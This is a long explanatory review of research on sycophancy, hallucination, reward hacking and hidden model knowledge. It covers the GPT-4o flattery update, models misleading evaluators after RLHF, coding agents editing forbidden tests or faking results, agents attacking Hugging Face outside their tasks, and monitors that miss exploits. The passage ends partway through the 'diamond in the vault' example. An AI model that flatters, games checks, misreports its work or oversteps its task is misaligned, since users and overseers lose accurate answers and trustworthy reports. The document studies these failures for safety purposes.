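Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

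Their poetry test shows most directly that the assistants knew the correct answer. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each while crediting it to someone else. The assistants often repeated the false attribution without correcting it. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" but treated it as a poem by Sylvia Plath because the user had.

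Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings encouraged this by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

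Other things being equal, people favoured answers that were truthful and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, which is similar to the five-point advantage that was enough to change the model's usual answer in the worked example.

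The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the test harsh. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

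The reward model seems to have had some knowledge that its usual choices did not reflect. It selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation. Part of the problem may therefore be how developers prompt a reward model, which is easier to fix than missing knowledge.

Optimising against the ordinary reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But choosing the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced both this repetition and the tendency to change answers to suit the user. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been its only cause.

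### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real example is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released and then withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

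OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

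The worked pair shows how this could happen. Suppose a correctness signal scores the true answer 1 and the pleasing answer 0. If the training score gives 80% of the weight to users' ratings and 20% to correctness, the true answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.64. A modest change in the weights, to 90% and 10%, puts the pleasing answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.64, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release used much the same proxy as the training. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

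In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI and does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

### When giving way is unreasonable

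A model that changes its answer after an objection may be behaving sensibly, because the user could be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model is 60% sure of A. A user who is right 80% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A falls to

(0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%,

so the model should switch. If it had been 99% sure of A, the probability would fall only to 96% and it should not. The way to detect sycophancy here is to check whether the model gives up firmly held answers less often than doubtful ones.

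*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families and different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which is hard to defend as a reasonable response to evidence.

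Some of the versions had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. This fits the finding that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Demonstrations of polite, accommodating answers might teach a model to defer to users, and preference training might then strengthen or preserve the habit.

Sycophancy may also be more than one problem. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. A fix for one kind may therefore not work on another that looks almost the same in the output.

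Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers do not test how people perceive the answers. This objection matters most for flattery, which depends on how people take it, and less for the poems, where the user's attribution was wrong whatever anyone thought of the answer's tone.

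### People who accept more wrong answers

Sycophancy experiments usually measure whether a model agrees with a user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training for approval made people worse at judging answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.)

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

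They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
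| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

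After training, the language model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it supported its choice with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before training, and 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors when judging the trained models' outputs. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in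 general.

The programming experiment, however, did not use human ratings in training. The reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The rule was therefore a reasonable stand-in for a hurried reviewer, but the result is also evidence about weak automatic tests.

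The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people with different abilities might give different results, but they note that companies often collect ratings from untrained users who spend about a minute on each. The models were small even by 2024 standards, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the models knew the right answers. Llama 2's standard context limit was 4,096 tokens, shorter than the average passage, so unless the researchers extended it, the model may have argued for answers without seeing all the evidence. The results show that approval can rise without a rise in correctness, but not how often the models concealed something they knew.

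### Claims compared with belief

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants by comparing versions of two small Llama models from before and after reinforcement learning aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or not told either way. The share of Llama-3-8b's responses claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

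| Information in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is strong evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation, because the prompt contained the correct information. Over 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

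To check what the models believed, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability p that a model gave to a statement being true. They compared this with its claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if it asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts only the first and last, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A systematic liar that denies the first two and asserts the others also scores 0.01, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The sign of the correlation distinguishes it from an honest model.

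After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. However, the index is undefined for a model that asserts every statement, and training pushed these assistants in that direction. The multiple-choice answers are also outputs that training could alter, so the table is firmer evidence than the index.

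The trained assistants also did more paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The harm to customers' decisions associated with paltering nearly doubled. These results are less certain than the counts of false product claims, because people often disagreed about which responses counted as bullshit.

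In a separate test, asking models to reason in writing before they answered increased paltering and empty rhetoric. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning can help a model recall a fact. However, an assistant rewarded in training for making sales may use that fact to sell more persuasively.

### Why a base model makes things up

Language models sometimes give false answers that please nobody in particular. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, even though it was told to reply only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token prediction produces them even when the training text contains no errors.

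The argument compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from plausible errors. A classifier receives an equal mixture of the two, with valid statements drawn as often as they occur in the training text and errors drawn at random. The language model itself can serve as the classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

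If this classifier wrongly accepts a share f of the errors, it accepts f|E| of them. The language model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate one of them at least f of the time.

Now suppose the classifier wrongly rejects a share g of the valid statements. A well-calibrated model gives the rejected group about as much probability as it has in the training text, within a margin δ. So the whole rejected group has a probability of at least g − δ. The valid statements in it can account for at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must belong to errors. Adding the two parts gives

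error rate ≥ f + g − |V|/|E| − δ.

The classifier's error rate is (f + g)/2, because half of its examples are valid. When the last two terms are small, a model therefore generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

Birthdays are hard to classify as right or wrong because they follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is Alan Turing's estimate of how much remains unseen. Models rarely get famous birthdays, such as Einstein's, wrong because they appear many times in the training text.

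Unlike with the repeated myths on TruthfulQA, the model lacks the fact when it makes these errors, but it may still know enough to say "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3's three different dates were a sign of uncertainty. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes when asked about them separately.

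Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that it holds only for calibrated base models. A program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would be a poor model of ordinary text.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

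They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

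| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the remaining 30, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. Ordinary grading gives them 70 and 76 points. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 70, but the second scores 76 − 3 × 24 = 4.

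Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school and university entrance examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the established tests should adopt them and state in the instructions how confident a model should be before answering. A model could then adjust to each threshold, whereas a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to have the right degree of caution.

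Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucinations would have little effect while most other tests reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the problem either, because those tests still reward guessing when the search fails.

Other objections are harder to answer. The penalty treats a wrong birthday and a dangerous medical error alike, and a biography with one false detail may count the same as one that is entirely invented. The paper concedes that its three categories are crude. The method also depends on the model having a usable estimate of its confidence. If a model is 95% sure that coughing stops heart attacks, a threshold of 75% won't prevent it from saying so. The argument also establishes which behaviour a score rewards, but not how much changing the score would reduce hallucination.

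Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Some newer work, including TriEval in 2026, still scores answers as right or wrong. Some training creates the same incentive to guess. For example, the mathematics rewards that Yue and colleagues studied gave a model no credit for admitting that it was stuck.

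## Rewarding answers that pass automatic tests

Grading that gives no credit for admitting failure encourages a model to guess. In programming, it can also encourage a model to make the tests pass without solving the problem.

Researchers call rewards from automatic checks verifiable rewards. For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. These rewards have an advantage over human ratings because the model can't make a broken program pass its tests by describing it confidently.

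Tests check only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a user wants a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests use 2, 7, 9 and 20. A function that returns true for 2 and 7 and false for everything else passes all four tests, but it is wrong about 3, 5 and 11. More tests would catch this error. A model that can edit files may also be able to change the tests or interfere with the software that runs them. Almost any set of tests is hackable in the strict sense that Skalse and colleagues defined, so the practical question is whether the model learns during training to pass the tests without doing the task.

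Models are more likely to learn to exploit the tests when problems are hard. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass 10% of the time and an exploit passes 90%. The model starts by trying the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and training changes only how often it tries each approach. Under the formula used earlier for the true and pleasing answers, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000. Its share of attempts rises from 0.1% to 75%. On an easy problem, where honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, the share stays at 0.1%.

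A better description of the task should help if a model exploits a test because it misunderstands what the user wants, but not if it already understands and exploits the test anyway.

### What models say about their own exploits

Misunderstanding is a good explanation for many older cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program didn't know what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was exploiting the score.

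METR, which evaluates AI models, thought this explanation no longer worked for the models it was testing. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program looked up the answer the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 10 times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

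The behaviour was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made them more likely to consider exploits and made exploits easier to find. Its tasks may also have been harder. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap* that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and set-ups, and don't show how common the behaviour is in leading models generally.

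The ten "no" answers are also weaker evidence about what o3 knew when it acted. METR presented the plan to o3 and asked for a judgement that it may not have made while writing the code. The question may also have encouraged o3 to admit fault, since chatbots often back down when users challenge them. But o3 defended its actions on other tasks, so it wasn't simply agreeing with an implied criticism. All ten answers were about the same plan, so they show that o3's judgement was stable but don't show whether it was typical.

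Text that a model writes before or while it acts is better evidence. METR and OpenAI searched a sample of o3's private reasoning and found passages about exploiting scorers that closely matched what the model described in its output. These passages show that o3 understood how its exploits worked, though a model can understand an exploit without considering whether the user would object.

METR added four different instructions to a task prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. The prompt stated what the user wanted, so ignorance of the user's wishes is a poor explanation for these results. However, o3 may not have counted its own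 plan as cheating, and the experiment covered only one task.

The Codex definition of misalignment depends less on what o3 was thinking at the time. Condition (b) requires only that the model can tell wanted outputs from unwanted ones, and an ability counts if a different prompt can bring it out. METR's follow-up question brought out this ability for the timing exploit. Whether o3 met condition (a) is less certain, because it may not have been able to write a program as fast as the task required. But it could presumably have written a slower one or reported that it had failed, and a user would prefer either to a program that only appears to work.

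### Tests that contradict the task

Exploits are hard to count when a high score could also come from honest work. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) therefore changed the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. LiveCodeBench contains short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains tasks that require changes to real software projects. The researchers told models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. They counted any pass as cheating.

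In one version, the researchers changed the expected result of a single test. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% on LiveCodeBench. In the other version, they added a copy of an existing test with a different expected result, so that the tests also contradicted each other. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

Passing the second version is better evidence that a model didn't just misunderstand the task. When only one expected value is wrong, a model might take the test as a clarification of what the user wants, as programmers often do when a description is vague. But no reading of the task can satisfy two tests that require different results from the same input, so a model can pass only by altering the tests, giving different answers to the same question, or interfering with the comparison.

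The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally cheated more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks left them a choice between cheating and failing.

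### Exploits when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could solve honestly, such as searching service logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. Separate software checked whether the result was correct and whether the model had used an exploit, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

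Some of these exploits may not count as cheating. In one run, o3 was meant to search a log, but it found a file of precomputed answers that the grading software had left nearby and copied them. The prompt did not forbid this or mention cheating, and a person in a hurry might have done the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated much more clearly when it had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the model. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as a way to save time or effort. This is consistent with the models treating exploits as ordinary problem-solving, but the justifications could also be rationalisations.

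The benchmark's most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same architecture and original training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, while V3's post-training relied mainly on demonstrations. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1–2.6%, compared with 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. The two models' whole post-training differed, so V3's demonstrations may have taught it to do tasks honestly, as well as R1-Zero's rewards having taught it to exploit them. (The rates for individual kinds of task are less reliable. V3's are as low as 0.4%, but with about 60 scored steps for each kind, a single exploit would already exceed 1%.)

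Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high exploit rates. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their post-training. Even these models used some exploits on harder tasks. Those tasks had the same loopholes as the standard ones, but an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls (such as running a command or opening a file) instead of 12.

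| Exploit rate | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own. We would expect this if exploits become more attractive as honest success becomes less likely. A developer who saw 0% on easy tasks could easily be overconfident about difficult ones.

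### A model's grasp of its evaluator

A model can understand a loophole without using it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured understanding and use separately. They use the name PRIME for a combination of three abilities: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass.

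In their main experiment, they trained an open coding model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems. They rewarded the model based on the share of tests each program passed, but the test set was incomplete and the software running it had three deliberate loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs really worked. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

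The average score on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The average score on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 of training and then fell to 12%, while the share of programs that were exploits rose to about 65%.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed each saved version of the model the same set of wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests. They asked about each of the three abilities, without revealing any scores, and had two other models grade the answers. The PRIME score is the share of these programs for which the model did well on all three.

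| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model begins to recognise correct and incorrect programs | 27 |
| Model begins to predict what the tests accept | 47 |
| Model begins to explain how exploits work | 103 |
| PRIME score reaches 35% | 124 |
| Exploits stay at 25% of programs or more | 164 |

The exact steps depend on where the researchers set the thresholds, but the PRIME score also predicted how often the model would later exploit the tests. Among versions of the model that did so less than 5% of the time, those with low PRIME scores had a rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had a rate of 37%.

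The model's reasoning changed too. At step 40, it treated 82% of the wrong programs as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. Both explanations of exploitation may therefore apply to the same model at different times. It may first find an exploit that it mistakes for a solution, then keep using it after learning that it isn't one.

Wang and colleagues suggested that shortcuts might teach a model to separate satisfying the evaluator from doing the task, and these results support that idea in this setting. However, direct questions about the tests might prompt an understanding that the model doesn't use when it writes code. To check this, Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns in the model's activations that were associated with the three abilities. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator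 fell only from 61% to 59%. The model therefore seems to use some of this information when it writes code. Suppressing the patterns also increased ordinary failures, and the researchers do not present it as a clean fix.

### How cheating affects measured ability

Exploits also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

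| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 40% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the three rules can give very different time horizons.

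None of the rules shows how many of the five tasks the model could have solved without cheating. Counting them as failures is accurate only if it could have solved none, and counting them as successes only if it could have solved all of them. Excluding them works only if they resemble the other five, which is doubtful if models cheat more on harder tasks. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared.

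### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Mistakes in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

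### Better tests

The most consistent evidence supports removing opportunities to cheat. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring software and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The drop shows that the models had fewer usable loopholes, but they may have been just as inclined to look for them.

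When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from models, cheating fell almost to zero, but legitimate performance also dropped because the models could no longer read the tests. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. It also worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it didn't stop other kinds of exploit.

Closing only some loopholes during training can shift a model's exploits to those left open. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes partway through training, the model concentrated on the third, which accounted for 85–91% of its exploits. Switching to the complete set of accurate tests worked much better, reducing exploits from 40% of programs to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%.

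Even then, the PRIME score hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests, exploits returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The accurate tests had changed the model's behavior without removing what it had learned about the loopholes.

### Clearer instructions and permission to stop

METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made little difference, but instructions had a large effect in some of the ImpossibleBench experiments. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

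The models and tasks differed, so the results may conflict for several reasons. One may be that the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt told models to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests instead of cheating, while METR's instructions mostly told o3 what not to do. GPT-5's fall to 1% suggests that it could recognise the contradictions all along, at least on short problems.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by reporting that the task needed a person's attention. On SWE-bench, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Like giving credit for "I don't know", this option gives a model an acceptable way to finish when it can't succeed honestly.

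### Penalties and changed training prompts

Developers can also have another model look for exploits during training and remove the reward when it finds one. In the example at the start of this section, the exploit earned 0.9 on average and honest work earned 0.1. A monitor that catches 88% of exploits would reduce the exploit's average reward to about 0.11, almost the same as for honest work. But an exploit that the monitor always misses would still earn 0.9, so training would favour it. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. METR warns that penalising detected exploits may teach models to cheat in subtler ways, and suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring software.

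Another method, inoculation prompting, uses a training prompt that explicitly justifies the unwanted behaviour, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Training on a faulty test with an ordinary prompt teaches a model to exploit the test in response to ordinary requests. If the prompt permits the exploit, the model can learn to associate the exploit with that permission. Developers then leave the permission out when people use the model.

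*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a test of this on two open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training when the prompt included a line about it, but almost never did without that line. The result comes from small models and a single loophole, and the trained models still exploit it if someone restores the line. A user might also write something similar by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide broader misbehaviour behind triggers in the context, and a sentence that permits cheating could be one of them.

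## Questions whose answers the evaluator cannot check

Better tests and closer monitoring help only when somebody can establish the right answer. For some questions nobody can, because the facts can't be observed or the evidence is too complicated for a person to follow. A model may still have learned the answer while learning to do another task well, but developers then have no direct way to reward it for giving that answer.

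### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts. But the developers can't check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" against her thoughts.

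Christiano called information accessible if developers can reach it by checking or by transfer. Checking means testing a claim against other accessible information. Transfer means that the simplest model that produces the checkable answers also produces the information in question. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow were an accurate physical simulation, developers could run it for longer to forecast next year without checking those forecasts. Christiano thought transfer was unreliable, and he didn't know whether long-range forecasts would turn out to be accessible.

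Everything else is inaccessible, meaning that ordinary training offers no dependable way to extract it, though another method might. For example, a patient can tell whether she is coughing, but not what her immune system is doing. Transfer seemed especially unlikely for Alice's thoughts, because a model can use a representation of them to predict her words without having the extra machinery needed to describe them.

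Christiano worried that people who could ask their AI systems only questions with checkable answers might lose out to systems that planned with everything they knew. He thought these people might be in the same position as a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company's code would become unmaintainable and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because it measures neither maintainability nor goodwill.

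### The argument from M, M* and BAD

Christiano compared three possible models, one of which, M, answers only accessible questions, such as what Alice will say. Another, M*, has everything in M plus a translator that turns the representation of Alice's thoughts into a description people can understand. M* must be more complex than M, since otherwise transfer would already have made her thoughts accessible.

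Developers can easily tell these two apart by asking about Alice's thoughts and penalising answers that are implausible or conflict with her behaviour. M cannot invent a credible story, so it does badly.

The trouble comes from the model that Christiano called BAD. It also uses M's machinery, but it replaces every question with another one, namely which answer will score best with the people training it. If L(x, y) is the loss they assign to answer y on question x, then

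BAD(x) = the y with the smallest L(x, y).

If BAD predicts the loss correctly, no model can have a lower loss than BAD on any question. Suppose Alice praises her job in public but has privately decided to leave. M* reports that she is unhappy. A rater who has heard only her public remarks finds this implausible, so BAD answers that she is happy. On questions that the rater can check, the true answer scores best, so BAD gives it.

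BAD may also be simpler than M*. Developers observe how raters score answers, so M can already predict the scores. BAD then only has to substitute one question for another, while M* needs a whole translator. A training procedure that favours simple models could therefore produce BAD even if the two scored equally well.

The argument has some weak points, and Christiano called it informal. A model with little information about its training would predict the raters poorly and score worse than M*. BAD may also use more computation per answer, because it works out what is true and then what to say about it. The claim about simplicity depends on how large the translator has to be. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing has already learned to describe people's thoughts in words, so the translator may add much less to the model than the argument suggests.

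### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the problem more concrete in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate.

The system's predictor takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video should get the best rating, and carries them out.

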